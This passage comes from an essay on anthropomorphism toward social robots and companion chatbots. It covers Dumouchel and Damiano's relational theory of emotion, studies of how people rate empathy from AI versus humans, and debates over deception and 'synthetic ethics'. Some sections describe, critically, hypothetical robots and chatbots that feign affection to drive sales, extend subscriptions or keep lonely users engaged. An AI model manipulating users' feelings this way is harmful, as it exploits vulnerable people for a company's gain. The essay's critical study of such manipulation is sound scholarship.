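Dumouchel's own defence doesn't depend on there being a good kind of anthropomorphism, because he denies that anthropomorphic remarks are primarily descriptions. He asks the reader to imagine borrowing a power jigsaw from a friend, who hands it over and says, "Be careful, it is a bit temperamental!" The friend is giving a warning, and a borrower who concluded that the friend believed power tools have moods would have misunderstood the remark.

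Dumouchel also denies that the remark is a metaphor, because no literal sentence would convey the same thing. "Be careful" alone wouldn't convey that the friend is worried more about the borrower's work than about the tool. A full list of the jigsaw's quirks and the right precaution for each would be accurate, but it would be a set of instructions. The friend's remark expresses trust by leaving the borrower to find out how and when to take care.

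Dumouchel thinks the driver who talks to her car doesn't believe that it has intentions either. She has noticed that its role has changed. While it ran, she could think of it purely in terms of where she wanted to go, but now she has to explain its behaviour "in relation to itself". People's best models for dealing with such things are other people, so she talks to the car as if it were a person. Dumouchel connects this with the ability to coordinate actions with someone else, which young infants have before they can attribute beliefs to anyone. He therefore concludes that anthropomorphism is "primarily a tool for interacting, not a description of the world".

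He also points out that people have usually reserved the word "anthropomorphism" for false attributions, which makes anthropomorphism a mistake by definition. Yet nobody has settled which attributions are false. People still disagree about whether a lobster can be afraid, and some behaviourists once thought it unscientific to attribute mental states even to human beings.

This account works for jigsaws but only partly for robots. The friend is talking to someone who also knows what a jigsaw is, whereas a robot's user is dealing with the robot itself. The driver's case is closer, but she sees her car as an ordinary machine again once a mechanic has fixed it, and nothing about the car encourages her to think otherwise. The designers of a social robot try to sustain for months the impression that it is more than an ordinary machine. Dumouchel concedes that anthropomorphic projections often lead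 people to believe, rightly or wrongly, that the thing has mental states like their own. He has to concede this, but it means the jigsaw example shows only that anthropomorphism can begin without that belief.

One rough test is to ask people directly. The jigsaw's owner would laugh at the idea that it had feelings, and adults who use chatbots tend to respond similarly. In interviews for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), almost all participants described the chatbots' empathy as a programmed simulation, though they didn't dismiss every part of it. One said that "you kind of get to fake yourself into believing" in the empathy because it is more comforting. Dumouchel's account has no obvious place for this attitude, which is neither an innocent turn of phrase like the friend's nor a plain false belief.

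Most of the children who played chess with the iCat, by contrast, agreed that it cared about them. Even if some only wanted to please the adults, they didn't treat the idea as a joke.

### Children

Noel and Amanda Sharkey raised this worry in a 2010 paper on robot nannies. They warned that robots tend to exploit, and even amplify, "children's natural anthropomorphism". A child may believe that a robotic caregiver sincerely cares, and may then rely on it.

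Damiano and Dumouchel agree that social roboticists exploit the tendency to anthropomorphise, and say they aren't sure whether robots amplify it. They object to the assumption that the tendency is limited to children or rests on a cognitive mistake. This objection is stronger against the old theory of anthropomorphism than against the Sharkeys, because even if adults anthropomorphise as much as children do, adults can usually stop and say what the machine is.

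The evidence on whether children can do this is mixed. In *Robotic pets in the lives of preschool children* (Kahn, Friedman and colleagues, 2006), 80 children aged roughly three to six had individual sessions with the robot dog AIBO and with a stuffed dog. They reasoned about the two in similar ways but behaved differently towards them. This fits Dumouchel's view that people's dealings with a thing don't simply follow from their beliefs about it. The result is also mildly reassuring, because the children may have been pretending about AIBO as they would about a soft toy. But a session with AIBO is very different from being in a robot's care every day, and amplification, if it happens, would take time.

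### Do beliefs about the other's mind matter?

Damiano and Dumouchel say that anthropomorphic talk need not express a belief. They also claim that affective coordination, in which agents shape each other's readiness to act by expressing emotion, "bypasses both theory of mind and folk psychology". On their view, a user can respond to a robot's expression without first working out what the robot thinks or feels.

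The claim could mean that people *can* respond without believing that the other has a mind, or that such beliefs make no difference to the response. Researchers can test the second, stronger reading by giving people the same empathic message and varying only what they are told about its author. If that reading is right, their responses should not differ.

In nine studies with over 6,000 people, Matan Rubin, Anat Perry and colleagues found that people rated identical messages as more empathic, supportive and authentic when they thought a human had written them, according to the Hebrew University's *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025). Zhao's *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al.* (2025) describes one study in which participants wrote about a recent emotional experience and waited 60 seconds, believing that either an AI or another participant was composing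 a reply. An AI wrote every reply, but the "human" replies scored 0.34 standard deviations higher for empathy, a small-to-medium effect. Zhao's replication, a student project with 272 participants and a different AI model, found a difference of 0.47. The label had a larger effect on whether the writer seemed to care or share the participant's feelings than on whether the writer seemed to understand.

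Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, also varied who actually wrote the reply. Each of their 1,454 participants read one medical question from an online forum, imagined being the patient, and rated the empathy of one answer from 1 to 5.

| Who wrote the answer | Participants thought a chatbot wrote it | Participants thought a physician wrote it |
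|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 3.30 | 3.65 |
| Physician | 2.33 | 2.58 |

The label had a large effect by the usual convention (a partial eta squared of 0.17), but the real author had a much larger one (0.60), and the two effects were independent. The analysis included only people who passed several checks, such as remembering who had supposedly written the answer, and the "physician" groups were about twice as large as the "chatbot" groups. If the checks removed more people from one side than the other, the comparison is less reliable.

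The label had the smallest effect in the experiments by Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*. Participants judged advice to a friend facing a break-up, half of it written by people and half by GPT-4. In the first experiment, with 641 participants, the label had no significant effect on any rating, though every average was slightly lower under the AI label. Almost a third of the original sample had failed to recall their instructions, so for the second experiment the researchers repeated the label on every page and added an icon. The 500 participants in that experiment rated advice labelled as AI-written lower for overall quality (by 0.26 standard deviations) and emotional empathy (by 0.21). The disagreement with Rubin's group is therefore more about the size of the effect than its direction. It may matter that Festor and colleagues'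 participants were judging advice meant for somebody else.

The bolder version of the bypass claim is therefore wrong, at least for written messages. The evidence supports the modest version much better. In Ruben and colleagues' study, people who knew they were reading a chatbot's answers still rated them as more empathic than answers they knew came from physicians. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, found a similar pattern when they told participants the truth and let them choose between a human and an AI. Participants mostly chose the human, but when they chose the AI, they rated its responses higher and felt more heard. They evidently didn't need to believe in a caring mind to benefit from the exchange.

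These experiments are also a somewhat unfair test of Damiano and Dumouchel's view. Asking how empathic a reply was partly means asking about the mind behind it, so a sensible person would take the label into account. A fairer test would measure the reply's effect on the reader, such as whether it calmed them or changed what they did next.

### From written replies to robots

Text-only studies can show that beliefs about an author affect how people judge words, but not how people react to a face, a gesture or a well-timed movement, which are the expressions that Damiano and Dumouchel say work directly. Most of these studies also stop after one reply, so the two parties have no chance to adjust to each other.

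Some laboratory findings support the idea that people respond directly to robots. Fujii and colleagues review studies in which people watching androids' facial expressions made matching facial movements. That is close to what Damiano and Dumouchel describe, although matching facial expressions is a small part of coordinating with someone.

Maier, Leonhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural dynamics of mental state attribution to social robot faces*, tested how prior information affects the way people see a robot's face. Sixty people rated photographs of 36 humanoid robots with roughly neutral expressions. They then heard a story about each robot, for instance that it taught social skills to people with autism or that it reported children to the secret police. When they saw the same faces afterwards, they rated the expressions of robots with bad stories 1.14 points lower on a seven-point scale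 than those of robots with neutral stories, and the expressions of robots with good stories only 0.17 points higher.

In a second experiment, the researchers recorded the brain activity of 30 people who had learned such stories. The stories affected a signal linked to early face perception, between about 130 and 180 milliseconds after the face appeared, and another linked to slower evaluation. So what people had heard about a robot influenced how they perceived its face before they could have reasoned about it. This challenges the idea that expression bypasses beliefs, but it also suggests that beliefs can affect perception without the deliberate interpretation that Damiano and Dumouchel reject.

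The stories had no detectable effect on a signal between those two that reflects fast emotional reactions, although such information usually does affect it when the face is human. Maier and colleagues infer that robots move people less than humans do. The result does not support the bypass claim, because if this fast reaction were independent of beliefs, it ought to be independent of them with human faces too. The participants were looking at still photographs, so the study leaves out the movement that Damiano and Dumouchel consider most important.

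A closer test would use a robot that some operators already control remotely, such as KASPAR. Researchers could keep its behaviour the same but tell half the users that a person was steering it and the other half that it was running by itself. If the users' expressions and actions stayed the same while their ratings of its empathy differed, Damiano and Dumouchel would have good evidence that users' beliefs about a robot can change without changing how they coordinate with it.

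## The charge of deception and the case-by-case ethics offered in reply

It may be wrong to offer people a robot's company even if they can respond to the robot without believing anything false about it. Sherry Turkle thinks it is, and wants social robots kept out of human relationships altogether.

### Turkle's case

*Anthropomorphism in Human–Robot Co-evolution* presents Turkle's argument through her writings from 2005 to 2011, which draw on her studies of children and old people with robots. She argues that a social robot's design invites users to treat it as having states of mind that they have to understand. The design also presses what she calls our "Darwinian buttons". Children want to nurture the robot, and in old people it can stir memories of past loves. Users tend to describe the love and care as mutual. Turkle thinks they come only from the user, and calls the result an "illusion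 of relationship". She fears that people who settle for it will drift away from one another while feeling that they have company.

Her argument is stronger than the word "deception" makes it sound. If these responses evolved long before machines, telling users the truth may not stop them. Users' contentment doesn't count against her argument either, because a successful illusion would also leave them content. Lonely people also have the most reason to accept a robot's company, and relatives who see them content may feel less need to visit.

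Damiano and Dumouchel list the harms that critics expect. Machines could take over the care of people with special needs and leave them cut off from social life. Companies could manipulate vulnerable users, people could come to prefer robots to each other, and children could miss part of their cognitive and social development. Turkle concludes that such machines "should not be allowed into the realm of human relationships".

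### DeLancey's objection

In his review of *Living with Robots*, Craig DeLancey complains that Damiano and Dumouchel would take away the best defence against bad robots, though he doesn't ask for a general ban. He points out that people feign emotions all the time, and that some are paid to do it. He expects that some robots will one day do the same while feeling nothing, and will persuade their owners to neglect other people and spend money on the machines instead. Companies, he predicts, will call this "effective marketing". He thinks the right response is to say that the robots don't have the emotions they fake and have no claim on anyone's resources. He believes that the relational theory of emotion rules this response out.

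He also argues that the theory leads to an absurd conclusion. A dog's capacity for emotion is enough reason to owe it some moral respect. In their book, Damiano and Dumouchel compare life with emotional robots to life with pets or a child's relationship with a stuffed toy. If an emotion is only a relation between partners, and a toy can be one of the partners, people owe the toy respect as well.

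Damiano and Dumouchel can reply that toys are only emotional regulators, but the problem remains for any robot that takes part in an exchange. They could separate emotional exchange from moral standing and say, for instance, that people owe respect only to beings that can suffer. That would be sensible, but it would make inner states matter again, at least in ethics.

Damiano and Dumouchel can also partly answer the worry about feigned emotion, because they judge sincerity by consistency. DeLancey's sales program "Stacey" fails that test, since its apologetic laugh leads only to a sales pitch. But a robot that flattered its owner every day for as long as the subscription lasted would pass. Damiano and Dumouchel would need a different objection to that robot, which DeLancey could still call a fake.

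### Against a general ban

Damiano and Dumouchel direct their replies at Turkle. They argue that anyone who condemns robots for simulating emotion has to condemn all of them equally. They compare a robot companion that helps autistic children develop social skills with a sex robot sold with an option for acting out an assault. They accept that the companion raises questions about the illusion of being cared for, but its makers, unlike the sex robot's, want to make a vulnerable person more capable.

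They also argue on practical grounds that social robots aren't going away, and that an ethicist who has rejected all of them has no advice to give to someone building one. In 2020 Damiano and Dumouchel added that the projects that need ethical approval are typically those for therapy, training and care, so a general condemnation could block only these. Other developers would carry on and write guidelines reflecting "common prejudices and economic interests".

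This is convincing against a total ban, but critics of deception don't have to support one. Dumouchel wrote in 2018 that the only coherent position for someone who sees robot emotion as deceptive is to condemn all social robots. This is wrong, because deceptions differ in how far they go, whom they affect and how much harm they do. Someone might accept a robot that a therapist uses for an hour a week but object to one that tells a widower every night that it loves him.

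K. G. and Joseph (2025), in *The compassion illusion*, take a middle position of this kind. They hold, as firmly as Turkle, that a machine can imitate the expression of empathy but not the experience, partly because compassion brings a moral obligation to the person in pain and a machine has no obligations. Yet they don't reject emotional AI, which they think can widen access to care. They want designers to make clear that the empathy is simulated and to add what they call "reflective friction". For example, after comforting someone, a chatbot might ask whether they would like to talk to a friend or a counsellor. The article is an opinion piece and doesn't test these proposals, but it shows that people who think machine empathy is inauthentic can still give designers specific advice.

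### Robots sold for acting out violence

The second project in the pair also gives Damiano and Dumouchel their sharpest argument. If a robot's suffering is only simulated, the violence against it must be simulated too, and the robot's maker can say that the violence hurts nobody. A critic who objects only that the robot is faking has no reply, and may even have given the maker this excuse. In her part of the 2018 paper, Damiano argues that the robot takes part in a social exchange, so the user really commits the assault, which she calls "the violation of an agent".

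This claim is stronger than she needs. DeLancey says that nobody could harm Stacey even by deleting every copy of the program, and the theory of affective coordination gives no reason to think otherwise about robots, since a machine may influence what people are ready to do without being able to suffer.

Wales (2020), in *Empathy and Instrumentalization*, describes a simpler explanation of what is wrong. Some philosophers use Kantian and virtue ethics to argue that callousness towards machines that act like people would make us inhumane and might damage our relations with each other. Wales also recalls Frederick Douglass's account of a slaveholder whose kindness turned to cruelty as she got used to owning people. A critic can accept this argument and still maintain that the robot feels nothing. Damiano and Dumouchel make much the same argument when they say that such robots encourage sexual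 violence and make it banal, but they offer no evidence that users carry the habit over to people.

### How synthetic ethics would work

Damiano and Dumouchel propose synthetic ethics as an alternative to a general verdict. It applies the method of understanding by building to moral questions. Ethicists work with roboticists from the first idea for a robot through design, construction and testing to its introduction among users. The ethicists and roboticists set up situations in which people interact with the robot, and observe how people treat it and whether their choices and values change. They then use what they learn to improve the robot and write guidelines for robots of that kind.

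Suppose a team is building a robot to teach children to take turns. Under a general rule against deception, the team would have to give up or add a warning. Using synthetic ethics, they would watch whether a child begins to take turns with the adult in the room or only with the robot. If only with the robot, they might have it hand the game over to the adult after each round, and recommend the same for later designs. Damiano and Dumouchel want robots to be "social connectors" in roughly this sense. They would still ask about deception as one question among several.

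Damiano sees the autism project as using one part of a child's capacity for social coordination, the readiness to anthropomorphise, to help other parts that work less well. The child doesn't have to believe the robot cares. Ethicists would then have to work out what makes the relationship genuine and what precautions it needs.

The approach draws partly on Aristotle's idea of practical wisdom, the ability to judge well in particular situations that no rule fully covers. Damiano and Dumouchel take from it an openness to the unexpected and close attention to what is new. They want "to discover new rules as needed" instead of judging every robot by a fixed list. But Aristotle also thought that a practically wise person must already have good aims. Damiano and Dumouchel name human flourishing as what to study but say little about what it consists of, so two observers could agree on everything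 a robot does to a child and still disagree about whether the child is better off.

It is also unclear how the procedure could lead to rejecting a robot. Damiano and Dumouchel say they want to support the spread of social robots, and that a robot's dangers should be treated as research questions, not as a cause for rejection. An ethicist with that aim can improve a robot but will find it hard to recommend abandoning one, though Damiano and Dumouchel would presumably want that for the robots sold for acting out violence.

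The two papers also say little about what users themselves should decide. By contrast, researchers working with the humanoid robot KASPAR held focus groups and then design sessions with autistic people, parents and professionals for *How to Implement Robots in Interventions for Children with Autism*, to work out what a robot-assisted therapy would need. Wood, Zaraki and colleagues (2019) say in *Developing Kaspar* that users' requirements have driven every change to the robot since 2005, a decade before Damiano introduced synthetic ethics. So developers can work case by case and involve the people affected without first adopting a relational theory of emotion.

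### One girl and two robots

Damiano and Dumouchel argue that a general condemnation would exclude therapies "that improve the social skills of children with special needs". One of the two studies they cite for this is by their former co-author Hagen Lehmann, with Iacono and colleagues. *Robot companions for children with down syndrome* (2014) involved a single child, despite its title. She played similar games with KASPAR and with IROMEC, a mobile robot without a human form, while the researchers monitored her behaviour.

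According to *Social Robots in Special Education*, a systematic review, the child was an eight-year-old girl, and an experimenter joined in the games. She interacted more with both the robot and the experimenter during the KASPAR sessions. Her response to the experimenter is more interesting because Turkle fears that robots draw people away from each other. But the researchers compared KASPAR with another robot, so the result doesn't show whether she would have done just as well with an ordinary toy.

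It also does not show that humanoid robots are generally better for children with Down syndrome. The same review covers a study in which Aslam and colleagues (2016) compared NAO, also a humanoid, with a Lego robot, working with four pupils aged 10 to 16. Three pupils engaged more with the Lego robot and the fourth showed no difference. All four made about as many errors with one robot as with the other.

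Lehmann's study is a reasonable small example of case-by-case inquiry, since the researchers looked closely at what two particular robots did for a particular child, but it is weak support for the claim that robots improve children's social skills. In the larger body of research on autism, Kouroupa, Laws and colleagues (2022) combined 12 randomised trials in a meta-analysis, *The use of social robots with children and young people*. Of the interventions they reviewed, 77% aimed to improve social and communication skills. Turkle could hardly object to that aim, so the disagreement over these robots should depend largely on whether the robots achieve it.

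### From limits to possibilities

In 2020, Damiano and Dumouchel described synthetic ethics as still in its infancy. They listed three works by others that they thought it had encouraged: a manuscript on affective robots and ethics by Rajaonah and colleagues, a chapter on homes in the digital age by Ocnarescu and Sciamma, and "Sympathy for Dolores", a 2019 article by Cappuccio and colleagues.

In their chapter *Emotions in (Human-Robot) Relation* (2023), Damiano and Dumouchel largely repeat the argument but ask whether robots can establish "meaningful" affective coordination with people. The added word is useful because a sales program might coordinate quite well with its target without doing so meaningfully.

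In their earlier papers, Damiano and Dumouchel complained that critics reduce ethics to prohibitions and restrictions. In her 2024 essay, Damiano called for a move from an ethics of limits to an ethics of possibilities, in which ethicists also ask what good could come of living with robots. She begins with an epistemology of artificial empathy, an account of what kind of knowledge the field produces, and uses it to define the basic elements of an ethics for the spread of these robots.

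But some of the possibilities robots offer depend on limits to how they are used. For example, an old woman can safely rely on a care robot's encouragement only if its maker has ruled out using that encouragement to sell her things. Damiano's programme also still consists mainly of principles, and neither the 2018 nor the 2020 paper follows a robot from its first design to the revision of an ethical rule.

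### Commercial motives without false beliefs

A company can exploit people's feelings for a robot even when those people know what it is. Wales points out that robots and apps that seem personal will be consumer products, designed to please their buyers. Owners will feel empathy for them anyway. Owners can either get used to treating an apparent person as an instrument or learn to suppress their empathy, and Wales thinks both would harm their relationships with other people. At the extreme, the robot becomes a "Narcissus-like mirror of my desires" and never requires its owner to change.

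Wales suggests that owners direct some of their empathy to the real people whose messages and books supplied the machine's training data. That might help a thoughtful owner, but it doesn't change the company's incentives.

K. G. and Joseph describe those incentives as an "empathy economy". Customer service bots use compassionate phrases to keep customers loyal, and digital companions express care so that people use them longer. Their proposal for transparency wouldn't solve this problem, because people can know that a chatbot's empathy is programmed and still take comfort from it.

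Damiano and Dumouchel say that if emotions arise between agents, a robot is "not manipulating the emotions of individual agents" but taking part in a shared process. But the robot could easily be doing both, as a con artist does. Their theory may even strengthen the commercial objection, because if a robot's expressions help determine what its user is ready to do, a company that controls those expressions has real influence over the user, whatever the user believes.

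Researchers could investigate this case by case, for instance by checking whether a robot becomes more affectionate when its owner tries to cancel a subscription. But they would need help from the company, which has little reason to cooperate if it profits from the affection. Damiano and Dumouchel accuse Turkle of influencing only projects that already need ethical approval. Synthetic ethics has much the same weakness unless a regulator can compel companies to take part.

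### Companion chatbots

Dumouchel's definition of a robot excludes chatbots, but the critics' arguments apply to them too. Turkle's objection covers every computer technology that prompts people to anthropomorphise it, and DeLancey's Stacey is only a voice on the telephone. K. G. and Joseph write mainly about software, including the chatbots Replika and Woebot.

The argument against a blanket ban extends easily to chatbots. One that a clinic uses between appointments and one that a company has tuned to keep people talking deserve separate judgements, just as two robots would.

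The argument from affective coordination is harder to extend to chatbots, because Damiano and Dumouchel's theory is about expressions that work directly, whereas a reader has to interpret a written message. A chatbot that speaks falls somewhere in between. But the definition of affective coordination doesn't require a body, and a chatbot that remembers months of conversation may adapt to its user more than the iCat did. Carnevale, Correani and Quagliarella also consider the role of the body in *Empatia artificiale e dialettiche della vulnerabilità*, which examines language models in psychotherapy through the relation between body, mind and technology.

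To cover companion chatbots, synthetic ethics would have to change more than the theory of emotion would. A therapist can watch a child with KASPAR and stop the session, but people often use companion chatbots alone. The company can also change a chatbot for all its users at once, so a judgement about one version may not hold for the next.

The stakes are similar, though. K. G. and Joseph cite research suggesting that chatbots can reduce loneliness and provide support where therapists are scarce, but also studies linking long use of social AI to less human contact. They suggest that a chatbot may satisfy people's social needs just enough to stop them from looking for anything deeper. Turkle had a similar fear about robots. Researchers could measure this effect by following users over time, and chatbot companies are best placed to do so because they hold the conversation logs and decide which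 version each person gets.
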